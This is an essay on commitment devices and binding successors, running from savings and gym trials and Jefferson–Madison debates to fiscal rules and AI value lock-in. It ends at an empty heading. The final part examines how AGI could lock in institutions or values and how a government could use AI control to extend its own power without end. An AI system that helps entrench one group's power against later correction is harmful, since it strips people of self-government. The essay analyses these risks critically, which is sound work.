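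Carrera and colleagues also offered $80 on condition that members visited the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Someone struggling to exercise has no obvious reason to want this, but between 27 and 34 per cent chose it. About half of those who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted one for fewer. The researchers found no sign that people had mixed up the two contracts, and conclude that many people were bad at judging what such an offer was worth to them.

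Like the payday borrowers, members showed some insight into their bias, since on average they valued a reward more than their own forecasts of earning it would justify. But this measure of self-awareness did not predict who accepted the contracts. When the researchers told members how often they had visited in the past and that people at the gym tended to overestimate their future visits, demand for the contracts fell. This makes sense if members who saw their bias more clearly realised that they might miss the target and lose the money.

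Carrera and colleagues estimate that members who accepted the 12-visit contract lost the equivalent of $18.69 each, judged by their long-run preferences. About 35 per cent missed the target and forfeited the $80. Others put off their visits and had to crowd them into the last days. Paying every member $1.90 per visit would have raised average attendance as much as the contract did and produced a larger total benefit.

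Other trials also show that demand for commitment is a poor sign of its value. *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2019) found that many students set themselves deadlines, but the deadlines did not raise the share of tasks they completed. In two trials reviewed by John, about a third fewer people wanted commitment when it was costly than when it was free. In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, only 10 per cent of participants paid to commit themselves.

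One success in John's review involved data-entry workers who could choose a contract that halved their pay on days when they missed a target. The 36 per cent who chose it met their targets 97 per cent of the time. They set their own targets, and set them low, but the experimenters fixed a large penalty, so workers could not choose one that was too weak.

All these trials asked people to choose their own constraints. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) compares letting borrowers choose regular payments with requiring them to pay that way. It reports that borrowers would pay less for their loans with more structure, but that lenders offer unstructured contracts that lead borrowers to default. *The controlled choice design and private paternalism in pawnshop borrowing* explains that randomly assigning people to no commitment, a free choice or a requirement lets researchers measure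 the effect on people who would have refused commitment as well as on those who would have accepted it. Anyone who wants to constrain other people needs this evidence, because the benefits to volunteers may be a poor guide to the effects on everyone else.

### How a constraint hides its own error

John's defaulters could at least see that something had gone wrong. When she offered clients the contract again, 71 per cent of those who had defaulted declined, compared with 35 per cent of those who had completed their plans. Some of the successful clients who declined may have had nothing else to save for, but the difference suggests that many defaulters learned from failing.

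A complete lock prevents this kind of learning because it removes the choices that would reveal the mistake. If the saver fixes her spending at 0.5, she will spend 0.5 whether θ is 0.8 or 2.4, and her bank records won't show that her tastes have doubled. If she were free to choose, she would spend 0.62 or 0.71 with the tastes she expected and 0.76 or 0.83 with doubled tastes.

In trials, a commitment that removes an option entirely can look more successful than one that penalizes people for choosing it, even if it suits them just as badly. Contracts with penalties have default rates because people can break them. In *When Commitment Fails*, John gives no follow-through rate for two commitments that removed an option, because the people who accepted them could not fail to follow through.

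Letting her spend freely produces more evidence, but high spending could come from either a stronger taste or a stronger present bias, and only a stronger taste is a reason to raise the limit. To tell them apart, the bank could ask her, well before the money becomes available, how much she wants to spend. Her answer would reflect a stronger taste that she already expects, but not present bias.

Complaints are further evidence, but the person who designs a constraint may have decided in advance to ignore them. Odysseus's order to tighten the ropes if he begged had this drawback.

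### Designs that limit the damage

Several measures can make a constraint less harmful if the forecast behind it is wrong. The saver's example allows an exact comparison of some of them.

| Arrangement | θ is 0.8 or 1.2, as expected | θ is doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Full freedom | −1.493 | −2.041 |
| Spending fixed at 0.5 | −1.386 | −2.079 |
| Spending capped at 0.6 | −1.427 | −1.938 |
| Fixed at 0.5, with exit for 10% of the budget | −1.386 | −2.357 |

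The cap of 0.6 is a *partial limit*. It is better than freedom whether or not her tastes double. If her forecast is right, the cap does 0.041 worse than fixing her spending at 0.5, but it protects her much better if her forecast is wrong. The cap is better than fixing her spending if the chance of doubling is above about 22 per cent. This suggests that a binder who is fairly sure a limit is needed, but unsure where to put it, should generally make it looser than the best forecast implies. How much looser depends on the likely size of the error.

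A *priced exit* lets people with urgent needs pay to leave, but it can make a saver worse off than having no exit. With a fee of 10 per cent, she stays if her tastes are as she expected and leaves if they have doubled. If she leaves, she loses more than she would with no exit, because she pays the fee and then overspends. Most of that extra loss would disappear if the bank shared the fees among its savers, as in the model of Beshears and colleagues. A sudden rise in the number of people paying to leave also suggests that the forecast was wrong.

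An *expiry date* limits how long a mistake can last. If the saver faces the same choice every year and her tastes have doubled for good, she loses 0.038 a year for ten years under a ten-year lock, and for only one year under a one-year lock. But if her original forecast was right and she has to renew the lock just when she could spend the money, her present bias will lead her to refuse, and she will lose 0.107 a year. She should therefore decide whether to renew some time before the money becomes available.

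In the Mindanao trial, the locks on 110 of the accounts with a fixed date ended within a year. Ashraf and colleagues report that the savers withdrew nothing from 109 of them and renewed the arrangement instead. This is encouraging evidence that people approved of the lock once they were free to leave it. The evidence is weaker because many of the accounts held only the opening deposit, which some people may not have thought worth collecting.

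A *cooling-off period* gives people time to withdraw before the constraint takes effect. It should work best against mistakes that depend on a passing mood, like buying a convertible on a sunny day. John's clients had a week between signing the contract and making the opening deposit, and she did not count those who changed their minds as having joined. More than half of those who joined still defaulted. They could not learn during that week how hard regular deposits would be, because they had not yet had to make any.

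A trial period that included the first few deposits would have been more informative. Of the 63 clients who defaulted, 43 made at most one deposit after the opening one, so a month without penalties would probably have spared most of them the penalty. But clients would have been under no pressure from the contract during that month, and some who went on to complete their plans might have stopped early.

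The best safeguard depends on which error is most likely. A looser limit helps if the saver may have misjudged her tastes, and an exception for illness or lost income helps if her circumstances may change. If she is unsure how strong a penalty she needs, it may be safer to let someone with evidence about similar people set it. Adding every safeguard could leave her with a constraint too weak to restrain her, and she would still have the trouble of arranging it.

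### Reasonable mistakes and people who are wronged

A constraint can turn out badly even though it was reasonable to impose it. Suppose the saver had good evidence that her tastes had only a 20 per cent chance of doubling. She was right to fix her spending at 0.5, because that was better on average than leaving it free or capping it at 0.6. If her tastes then double, she has been unlucky, but her decision was still good. Conversely, someone who locks up her money on a hunch has decided badly, even if the lock happens to suit her.

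The same distinction applies to the defaulters in the Philippines. A client who defaulted because the family's main earner fell seriously ill may have made a sensible original decision, while one who chose the smallest penalty after failing to keep many similar resolutions probably did not. Both may have lost the same amount, so we can't judge from the size of a loss whether the original decision was reasonable.

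Whether a constraint wronged the person it bound is a separate question, which arises mainly when someone else designed or imposed it. The answer depends on what each side knew as well as on consent. Before the trial, a bank could reasonably have expected most clients to complete their plans. Afterwards, it would know that 55 per cent had defaulted, and a new client probably would not. If the bank sold her the same contract without telling her, she could fairly complain even though she had agreed to every term.

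Her complaint would be stronger if the bank profited from her mistake. John avoided this problem by sending the penalties to charity, but Bai and colleagues found that the health-care provider in Punjab profited from failed contracts. Such a provider has a reason not to correct its customers' forecasts, so its judgement that the contract is good for them deserves less trust.

Someone who constrains others in good faith may also owe them something if the forecast proves wrong, even if the original decision was not blameworthy. A parent who stops a daughter from spending her savings, and then learns that she needed the money for a course, may have acted reasonably. But the daughter has still lost something through a decision she did not make, and her parent may owe her help with the fees.

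Even if a constraint was reasonable at the start, continuing to enforce it once the mistake is known is a new decision, which the binder has to justify with the evidence available now. If Odysseus's crew had seen a reef ahead that only he could steer them past, his order to be tied up would have been just as sensible when he gave it, but they would no longer have had a good reason to keep him tied.

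## When may a government or constitution bind its successors?

A constitution can bind people after everyone who adopted it has died, whereas Odysseus himself gave the order to be tied up, and his crew could always untie him. People can usually amend an old constitution, but often only with a larger majority than an ordinary law needs. A rule is *entrenched* when it is harder to repeal than it was to adopt.

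### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson and James Madison, two founders of the United States, argued about this by letter. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), Jefferson held that no generation has the right to bind the next. He wrote that the earth belongs to the living "in usufruct", meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it produces only while they live. He argued that the law may give a dead man's land to his creditors because his society has authority over that land, but no higher authority can hand over the land of a whole generation, so the next generation does not owe its debts.

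To work out how long a generation lasts, Thomas Jefferson first imagined people who were all born on the same day, came of age at 21 and died 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he used mortality tables by the French naturalist Buffon to calculate that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that a law or constitution enforced for longer than that is "an act of force and not of right".

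Jefferson's expiry date would end a law before most of the adults who could vote on it had died, but it wouldn't secure the consent of everyone living under it. In the stable population he assumed, by the time half the original adults have died, half the living adults will have come of age since the law passed. In the law's eighteenth year, nearly half of all adults would therefore be living under a law they had been too young to vote on.

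Jefferson anticipated the objection that people who can repeal a law are as free as if it had expired. He answered that repeal is harder than it looks, because factions capture legislatures, bribery corrupts them and every proposal meets obstacles. Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), pointed out that the same obstacles would block renewal. Suppose a minority of 45 per cent can stop any bill. It can block the repeal of a law that the other 55 per cent want to abolish, but if laws expire, it can also block the renewal of one that the 55 per cent want to keep.

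Madison thought the second danger was worse, since most property rights depend on ordinary laws. Property would lose value as each expiry date approached, and people would fight over what should replace the old rules. A constitution with an expiry date would also lose the respect that comes with age, and might leave the country without a government if nobody could agree on a replacement. These are predictions about how legislatures and citizens behave, and neither letter offers evidence for them. Testing them would require knowing how often legislatures let good laws lapse, and how often they keep bad ones because repeal is too much trouble.

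Madison had a better argument about debt. The living inherit improvements as well as obligations, and some debts, such as those taken on to repel an invasion, benefit people not yet born. He thought it fair to pass on a debt as long as it does not exceed the benefits passed on with it. Jefferson had imagined a generation of Frenchmen who borrow from Genoa, spend the money on pleasure, and leave their successors to pay 12.5 per cent interest for ever. That loan would be unfair by Madison's test too. The two men disagree about debt taken on to repel an invasion, which Jefferson would cancel after 19 years.

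Madison's test still relies on a forecast, because it counts something as a benefit only if later people will be glad to have it. That forecast is safe when the benefit is protection from conquest, but much riskier when it is a particular church, tax or form of property.

For constitutions and ordinary laws, Madison relied on *tacit assent*, the idea that people accept a law if they do not object to it. He argued that even majority rule depends on this idea, since it binds people who never explicitly agreed to it. That seems right, but silence is weaker evidence of assent the more entrenched a rule is, because people may put up with a rule they dislike if they know they cannot gather enough votes to change it.

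### Where the comparison with Ulysses holds

Elster quotes an early version of the Ulysses comparison from the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza. Spinoza wrote that kings tell their judges to apply the law even against the king's own commands, just as Ulysses told his crew to ignore his later orders. The comparison works well for a king because one man gives both orders. In a 1979 book, Elster extended it to electorates, suggesting that they use periodic elections to protect themselves against their own impulsiveness.

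He later retreated from this for two reasons. Constitutions often bind people other than those who wrote them, and they may not bind anyone, since nothing outside a society enforces its commitments. He also wrote that society has "neither an ego nor an id". In his view, one part of a person plans on behalf of the whole, but no group of citizens has a built-in claim to speak for everyone.

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, defended entrenched rules on different grounds, which Kis (2009) sets out in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*. People cannot decide anything together until they have settled how to decide. If the losers of every vote could reopen the question of how to vote, no decision would stand. Later generations therefore gain from inheriting a procedure that they cannot easily revise, even if they are perfectly rational and nobody expects otherwise.

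The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied that this isn't precommitment. Ulysses wanted to prevent one particular act, whereas people who settle on a voting procedure leave its results open. Waldron thought that anyone who wants a constitution to rule out particular decisions, such as limits on speech, needs an argument other than the comparison with Ulysses.

Waldron's main objection concerns good-faith disagreement. Suppose 60 per cent of a founding assembly voted to protect all political speech, and 60 per cent of a later legislature wants to ban some of it. Odysseus's crew knew that the song would cause his later order, but here nothing has clouded anyone's judgement. People disagreed at both dates, and the balance of opinion has shifted. He saw no reason to treat the earlier majority as the community's true voice and the later one as a lapse. He accepted that legislatures sometimes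 panic, but thought a compulsory delay would deal with this without taking the decision away from them.

He also objected to comparing judges with Odysseus's crew, who had exact instructions. A constitution usually states an abstract principle, and judges have to decide for themselves what it rules out, so the founders do not really control the outcome.

Kis accepts these differences but argues that if disagreement and independent judgement make judicial review undemocratic, they make parliaments undemocratic too, a conclusion Waldron rejects. Elected representatives are also a small group who use their own judgement, and most citizens may disagree with a law that most representatives support. Voters can remove representatives more easily than judges, but Waldron would need to base his argument on that difference.

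Kis suggests contrasting two procedures instead of a calm earlier self and a frenzied later one. People may reasonably bind themselves to one procedure because it is more likely than another to produce correct decisions. This defence of constitutional limits is more promising, but it no longer depends on expecting later citizens to want the wrong things. It also faces a version of Waldron's problem, since people who disagree about which decisions are correct may also disagree about which procedure is more likely to produce them.

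The original comparison with Ulysses still fits some cases closely. One example is a parliament that requires two votes, three months apart, before it can suspend civil liberties. The same members will probably still be sitting when an emergency comes, they know what kind of pressure to expect, and most of them are likely to return to their earlier view once the alarm has passed. The comparison fits less well as members are replaced by others with different convictions. Pelc's question about which Ulysses the crew should trust is then much harder to answer, because no one has warned the crew of a particular pressure that will temporarily distort the later members' judgment.

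### How a consistent group of people can make inconsistent choices

A group can reverse its own decisions even if none of its members ever does. The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved this, as reported in Halac and Yared's *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks* (2014). Suppose two citizens must choose between a project that gives each of them 6 units of benefit in year 1 and one that gives each 10 in year 2. The patient citizen multiplies benefits by 0.9 for each year of delay, and the impatient one multiplies them by 0.2. Because both discount at a constant rate, Strotz's result implies that neither will ever abandon a plan. A planner adds up their valuations.

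| | 6 in year 1 | 10 in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Judged in year 0** | | |
| Patient citizen | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| Impatient citizen | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Total | 6.6 | 8.5 |
| **Judged in year 1** | | |
| Patient citizen | 6 | 9 |
| Impatient citizen | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 11 |

In year 0 the planner chooses to wait for the project worth 10, but in year 1 she takes the one worth 6. The patient citizen wants to wait in both years, and the impatient citizen never does. The planner changes her mind because the impatient citizen cares little about either project while both are distant, but would lose 4 by waiting once the first is available.

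Jackson and Yariv showed that if people differ in how they discount the future, any method of combining their preferences will be inconsistent over time unless it lets one person dictate the result or sometimes overrules a unanimous preference. If the method adds up people's satisfactions, the group will be present-biased.

The saver who locks up her money overrules only herself, whereas a planner who locks in the 10 sides with the patient citizen against the impatient one, who would have opposed the lock in year 0 as well. An observer who saw only the planner's choices could miss this difference and recommend the saver's remedy. There may be good reasons for the planner's lock, such as the interests of people not yet born, but she cannot defend it as self-control, because neither citizen has a lapse to prevent. This numerical example illustrates Waldron's point about disagreement.

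### Borrowing to restrict the next government

A government may correctly predict its successor's preferences and use the prediction only to advance its own. Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, consider a conservative government that wants low public spending and knows its successor will want more. It cannot forbid its successor to spend, but it can leave a debt that leads the successor to spend less.

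Suppose the next government would spend 30 if it inherited no debt, and the conservatives would like it to spend 20. If it inherits a debt of 10, it also has to raise taxes to repay that debt. Each further rise in taxes does more damage than the last, so the government might spend only 25. Leaving the debt also hurts the conservatives, because taxes that are too low now and too high later do more harm than steady ones. If they care enough about holding spending down to accept that harm, which Persson and Svensson call being stubborn, they borrow more than they would if they expected to stay in power.

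A left-wing government that expects to lose to conservatives has the opposite incentive. If it pays off debt, its successor will find public spending cheaper and do more of it. In a rival model by Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini, both sides borrow because they disagree about what to spend money on. A government that favours defence and expects to lose to one that favours welfare can borrow for defence now, knowing that the repayments will mostly come out of welfare.

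In *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*, Pettersson Lidbom (1997) tested the two predictions on 277 Swedish municipalities over seven elections between 1976 and 1994. Right-wing governments that were certain to lose built up 15 per cent more debt than those certain to win, while left-wing governments that were certain to lose held 11 per cent less than those certain to win. This fits Persson and Svensson's model better than the rival one.

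Pettersson Lidbom could not observe how likely each government thought it was to lose, so he estimated this from how often power had changed hands in its municipality. The estimate could mislead if places with unstable politics also borrow differently for some other reason, although he tested for lasting differences between municipalities and found none that mattered. Four earlier studies, which used national or American data, had found no systematic evidence that governments use debt in this way. The Swedish data are better suited to the question because they cover nearly 2,000 elections held under the same rules.

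In both models, governments use debt more aggressively the more certain they are of losing power and the more their successors disagree with them. A better forecast therefore strengthens the motive for the constraint without helping to justify it. The voters who elect the next government may, after careful thought, want higher spending. The departing government restricts them because their preference differs from its own, and it does so by taking on debt it would not have chosen if it had expected to stay in power.

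That last feature suggests a test for other constraints, which is whether a government would accept the same limit while it expected to stay in office. If so, it may have a reason for the limit that its opponents could share. If it wants the limit only when it expects to lose, it is probably trying to govern after its defeat. A government can pass this test and still be wrong, for instance if it would be willing to bind everyone to its own religion.

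### Limits on public spending

Amador and colleagues apply their model of the saver to what they call a fiscal constitution. Citizens value public services g and private consumption c at θU(g) + W(c), where θ is now the social value of public services, which only the government learns. The government values the same outcome at θU(g)/β + W(c). If β = 0.8, it gives public services 25 per cent more weight than citizens do. This puts the government in the same position as the saver's later self, so under the same condition on how θ is distributed, the best rule is a ceiling on public spending.

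Citizens use the ceiling to hold officials to what citizens want. They are still present while it applies, and can raise it if they come to want more public services. This makes the ceiling easier to justify than a rule that one generation of citizens imposes on another.

How far the justification goes depends on the source of the government's bias. Halac and Yared give turnover as one explanation. A minister with an even chance of losing office may count later spending at half its value, because somebody else may control it. Citizens who expect to stay in the country don't share this bias, so a ceiling protects them from it. Their other explanation is Jackson and Yariv's theorem. If that is the source, the government may be faithfully reflecting its citizens' disagreements, and a ceiling favors the more patient citizens.

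Halac and Yared also consider spending needs that persist, so that one bad year is likely to follow another. If needs in different years are unrelated, the best long-term rule is the one a government would choose afresh at the start of each year. With persistent needs, the founders can do better by threatening to relax the rule next year if the government spends heavily this year.

A laxer rule can be a threat because, at the start of a year, before the government feels the pull of immediate spending, it does not want its later self to overspend. If its needs are low now, they will probably be low next year too, and a lax rule would then do a lot of harm. If its needs are high now, it will probably have good reason to spend next year anyway, so a lax rule would do less harm. The threat therefore deters a government that is only pretending to be in need more than it deters one that really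 is.

The threat works only if the founders carry it out. After a year of high spending, the government then faces a rule that everyone can see is too lax and would replace if they could. Halac and Yared show that under such a rule, a run of bad years can drive the government to the maximum possible debt in the long run. If each year's government could choose the best rule from then on, the government would build up savings, at least when the interest rate equals the rate at which society discounts the future.

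The founders' rule is better by their own ranking because they give less weight to distant years, but the people living in those years would have good reason to complain. A saver bound by the plan that was best at the outset at least approved it herself earlier, while people born later bear the burden of a rule that others approved.

A country's fiscal rule can also affect people abroad. Halac and Yared (2015), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion in a World Economy*, describe how Germany cut its deficit from 4.2 to 0.2 per cent of GDP between 2003 and 2008, while Greece's rose from 7.8 to 10.2 per cent. German saving helped lower interest rates across the region, which encouraged other governments to borrow. In their model, if governments are strongly biased towards spending, countries that choose their rules together should choose looser ones than they would separately, because looser rules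 raise interest rates and so discourage everyone from borrowing.

### Rules that governments can break

The saver's bank could refuse to give her the money, but few institutions can refuse a government. *Parchment and Politics*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, asks what would restrain a popular president who wants to do something the constitution forbids, as the ropes restrained Ulysses.

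The nearest thing to a binding fiscal rule is a penalty for breaking it. Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement*, assume that a government can borrow as much as it likes and that society can only punish it afterwards. The punishment has an upper limit and hurts society as well as the government. For example, European Union countries that broke their fiscal rules paid interest rates 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points higher on average than countries that complied, and taxpayers bear that cost.

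If needs are distributed in a certain way, the best rule is a deficit limit with the maximum penalty for any breach. Small fines for small breaches do worse because they harm society without deterring much. If the maximum penalty is too weak to enforce the ideal limit, society must choose between a looser limit that the government will always keep and a tighter one that it will sometimes break.

Suppose a tight limit is worth 1 unit to society in each ordinary year, but in a crisis the government breaks it and society loses 10 units from the penalty. A looser limit, which the government would keep even in a crisis, is worth 0.3 units every year. Over twenty years with one crisis, the tight limit is worth 19 − 10 = 9 and the loose one 6. With three crises, the tight limit is worth 17 − 30 = −13, while the loose one is still worth 6. Halac and Yared prove more generally that the best limit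 allows for breaches only if penalties are weak and the needs that cause breaches are fairly rare. A country that finds a stronger way to enforce its limit should also tighten it.

A single breach is therefore poor evidence that a rule has failed, but governments break their rules too often for this argument to explain easily. The number of countries with fiscal rules rose from seven in 1990 to 92 in 2015, and according to the International Monetary Fund, governments complied only about half the time. They broke the rules more often where legal and political institutions were weak, where limits were strict, and after bad economic news. Breaches after bad news are consistent with the theory, but routine breaches suggest that many limits were too strict for the penalties to enforce, or that nobody imposed the penalties.

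Breaking a rule once can also lead later governments to abandon it. Chile's government breached its fiscal rule in 2009, during the financial crisis, and the next administration continued to ignore it. An escape clause, such as the one in Switzerland's "debt brake", may prevent this by stating in advance when the government can exceed the limit and what it must do afterwards. A government that uses the clause is still following the rule, so its successor has less excuse to abandon it.

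Evidence that fiscal rules reduce deficits would not show that the rules are justified, because a rule could hold spending down even after citizens had come to want more of it. Like the saver's bank records, the government's accounts would show that it had kept to the limit, but not whether citizens still wanted that limit.

### Which reasons survive when the binder and the bound are different people

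The saver could defend her lock by saying that she had agreed to it, knew her own weakness and would be glad of it later. A founding generation cannot say that its successors agreed to be bound, and it has little evidence about what their weaknesses will be or whether they will be glad of the limits. Some reasons for binding them remain, and each supports a different kind of limit.

Holmes's argument supports rules that later people need in order to decide anything. A ban on cancelling elections removes an option from one legislature but keeps every other option open to later voters. Banning logging in a forest similarly lets the next generation decide what to do with it. The argument shows only that a procedure must be harder to change than the decisions made under it. It would not justify making the procedure nearly impossible to amend or entrenching a particular tax rate.

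The case for fiscal rules supports limiting officials for the benefit of citizens, so the limits should be hard for officials to change and easier for citizens. If a referendum can lift a spending cap but the finance minister can't, the cap restrains the official with the bias. If a referendum can't lift it either, the cap also restrains citizens, who may want something different from what earlier generations wanted.

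A limit may also protect people whom later decision-makers would harm. Because the later majority is choosing for others as well as for itself, its preference can't settle the matter. Holmes quotes Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote in a 1943 case about compulsory flag salutes that a bill of rights exists to place certain subjects beyond the reach of majorities. Kis argues that people who suffer systematic discrimination are subjects of somebody else's rule rather than partners in self-government. Citizens disagree about which rights matter this much, as Waldron would insist, so the argument is strongest for rights people need to take part in that disagreement, such as voting and free speech.

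Binding later governments can protect future generations. Jefferson wanted the new French constitution to forbid any debt that would take more than 19 years to repay. This limit on later French governments would have spared people from inheriting their debts. Despite his objections, Madison wrote that he would be delighted to see the United States adopt the principle as a "salutary curb" on the living, though he had little hope that it would.

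None of these reasons applies to a government that expects its successors to hold different values and wants to stop them from acting on those values. The government may be right that its own values are better, but it has to defend them to people who can reject them, because its forecast shows only that its successors will disagree.

Some of these reasons also last longer than others. A cap based on expected spending needs becomes less reliable as those needs change. Social scientists can forecast a population's values with some confidence for perhaps twenty or thirty years. Jefferson chose 19 years because of who would still be alive, but that is also a sensible interval for reviewing a limit that depends on a forecast. A ban on cancelling elections can reasonably last longer, because it doesn't depend on knowing what voters will want.

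## Do expected preferences justify locking in AI governance or the values given to AI systems?

The people who write a constitution eventually die, and later judges have to decide for themselves what it requires. Both facts limit how long one generation can bind the next, and advanced AI may remove both limits. *Lock-in* is a state in which an institution or a set of values is impossible or prohibitively difficult to change.

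### Why lock-in may become feasible

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do more or less any intellectual work people can, would allow an institution to pursue almost any goal for millions of years. The institution could train an AI system to judge as its founders would have, even on questions they never considered. Digital error correction would keep stored copies of the system exact, and storing them in many places would let some survive a local disaster.

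Institutions today also must rely on staff who have their own aims. AI systems could replace those staff, although Finnveden and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to give such systems the intended goals reliably, and that a system's goals might drift as it learned. Their main remedy for drift was to start an unaltered copy of the original system whenever a decision was difficult or important. Several copies could receive the facts in different ways and then discuss the answer. The institution would still have to defend itself, so they assumed that most of the world's military and economic powers would support it.

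In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares consulting an exact copy to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US constitution. Consulting a copy would largely answer Waldron's point that founders cannot control how judges apply an abstract principle. But an exact copy preserves the founders' errors of reasoning as well as their aims. In a comment on the argument of Finnveden and colleagues, Wei Dai imagined a civilisation committed to producing happiness, whose AI systems accept a faulty argument that some other way of producing it is better. If the original system was prone to the same error, a fresh copy would probably accept the argument too.

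MacAskill's Forethought essay describes other ways in which early choices could last. Rulers who never aged could stay in power, and people might alter their own minds so that no evidence could change a given belief. Governments could design the next generation to share their values. The shocks that upset earlier regimes may also become rare, for example if one power has no rivals left or if defence becomes much easier than attack. Lock-in could also start small, through what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for ten years uses them to secure another twenty, and then another forty.

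The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing MacAskill's 2022 book in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects that the idea of lock-in combines two processes. A single lasting power might take over the world and impose its values, or competition among many groups might gradually make the most successful values universal. Hanson doubts the first, partly because immortality does not keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change.

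This objection is weaker for an institution that can consult fresh copies, since a firm cannot bring back its founders to check on their successors. The copies help only if people can align AI systems and the institution keeps consulting them. Even if lock-in is feasible, it may be unlikely. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps almost nobody would want to build an institution whose goals they could not later change.

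### Protecting values from later rulers

People might want lock-in because they fear what later rulers will do. Someone who cares about liberal democracy may think it reckless to leave its survival to chance. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill points out that a fascist could reason the same way about the danger of communism or liberal democracy. The democrat and the fascist both predict that later rulers may want something different, and both count only their own preferences. That prediction doesn't establish which of them is entitled to act on it.

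The argument is better when it is based on the preferences of the people those rulers would exclude. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, none of whom would rebel. The case for a rule against giving one person control of such forces depends on the expectation that somebody will want that control, and history offers plenty of evidence for this. It includes the preferences of everyone who would lose their say, without requiring a prediction of how they would use it.

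MacAskill thinks people under a future dictatorship would probably support it, because the regime would have designed them to. Their support, like the recruit's approval of enlisting, would be poor evidence that the constraint was justified.

### Guarantees to rivals

A country may also want to bind itself because others fear what it will later want. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a future in which the United States seems likely to develop powerful AI well before its rivals. A rival might expect the US to use this lead to destroy it as an independent state, and so attack first. The US could make such a war less likely by showing that it would not use its lead this way.

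Suppose the rival would lose 100 if the US destroyed it and 30 in a war that prevented this. It prefers war only if it thinks the chance of being destroyed without one is above 30 per cent. A guarantee that lowers its estimate from 40 to 25 per cent therefore prevents war, even though the rival is still far from convinced that it is safe.

The forecast that matters here is the rival's prediction of what a later American government will want. Officials who sincerely promise restraint may lose office to others who want domination, or may come to want it themselves once they can achieve it. Patell and Guest call this difficulty *type shift*.

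Many ordinary signals of good faith therefore fail. If an aggressive government values domination at 100 and the reputation it would lose by breaking a promise at 20, it will break the promise. Spending money now to show good intentions also fails, because an aggressive government would spend it too, to avoid an attack until it was strong enough to dominate. Patell and Guest find it more promising for the US to place assets in escrow, which it would forfeit if it broke its word. In this example, the US would have to value those assets at more than 80, since it would also lose 20 in reputation, and it must not be able to seize them back.

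A stronger guarantee would make domination impossible. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their *model specifications*, the documents that define how AI systems should behave, and train the systems to refuse to help violate that sovereignty. Rivals would have to verify that the systems refused and that no secret systems existed. The systems would also have to refuse to help build successors without the same guarantee. Patell and Guest warn that a technique able to preserve respect for sovereignty indefinitely could also preserve malicious principles.

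The guarantee may not have to last that long. Patell and Guest note that a rival might need reassurance only until it catches up or the strategic situation otherwise changes. Their argument is based on the preferences of two governments that both want to avoid a war, so it supports temporary limits on particular acts but gives neither government a reason to lock in its wider values.

### Mistakes that later people might correct

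The main argument against lock-in is that present values may be wrong. Finnveden and colleagues regard a stable institution with poorly chosen and inflexible values as a possible existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's whole future. The chance to learn more by waiting was a reason to leave the forest standing, and it is also a reason to avoid lock-in. Here there is the further hope that later people will judge better than we do.

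MacAskill suggests in the Forethought essay that moral progress may depend on new generations forming their own views, because older people rarely change theirs. If parents and companies can choose what newcomers will value, this source of correction could disappear even without a dictator.

This argument requires only that later people will sometimes notice mistakes we cannot see, which is a more modest expectation than a forecast of what they will want. Their preferences matter here because of how they form them, so values that somebody has designed into these people carry little weight. The argument does not imply that every change will be an improvement.

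However, if society leaves every option open, the first group with enough power could close them off. In his book, MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which society may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. His ideal is a "long reflection", a secure period, perhaps centuries long, in which people debate what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible.

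In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson replies that a central body strong enough to protect such a period, or to limit competition between nations, could lock values in. He expects values to converge much faster under such a body than under competition. This is a serious objection to a world authority with broad powers, but a weaker one to narrow rules that several countries enforce on one another. Competition, Hanson's alternative, also needs a defence, because it favours the preferences of whoever prevails, and the values that help a group grow or win wars may not be the ones people would choose after reflection.

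### Commitments that expire

An explicitly temporary commitment offers some protection without requiring anyone to know what people will want forever. The Forethought essay suggests that countries could use AI systems to enforce treaties, and that both sides would often benefit by avoiding conflict. MacAskill notes that desirable treaties need not be indefinite. For example, two governments might limit their military AI for ten years and then decide whether to renew the agreement.

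Expiry dates suit a field in which forecasts go out of date quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a decade. Jefferson's 19 years would then be far too long for a rule that depends on what AI can do. But human deliberation would not speed up to match. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours. If governments had to renew every rule each year, they might have no time to think about any of them.

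A temporary commitment can also fail to end. Suppose a government takes emergency control of its country's AI systems for ten years. If it can use those systems to influence the vote on renewal, it may gain enough power before the ten years are up to keep extending its control indefinitely. The people who benefit from a power should therefore not control its renewal, and the power should lapse if nobody renews it.

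The opposite default may be better for limits on dangerous uses of AI. If a treaty lapses unless both countries renew it, either can end the limits by doing nothing, much as Madison feared that a minority could end a good law by blocking its renewal. A treaty that continues until both countries agree to end it avoids this problem, but it could become permanent, so it should cover only a few clearly defined acts.

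### Anthropic's commitment to pause

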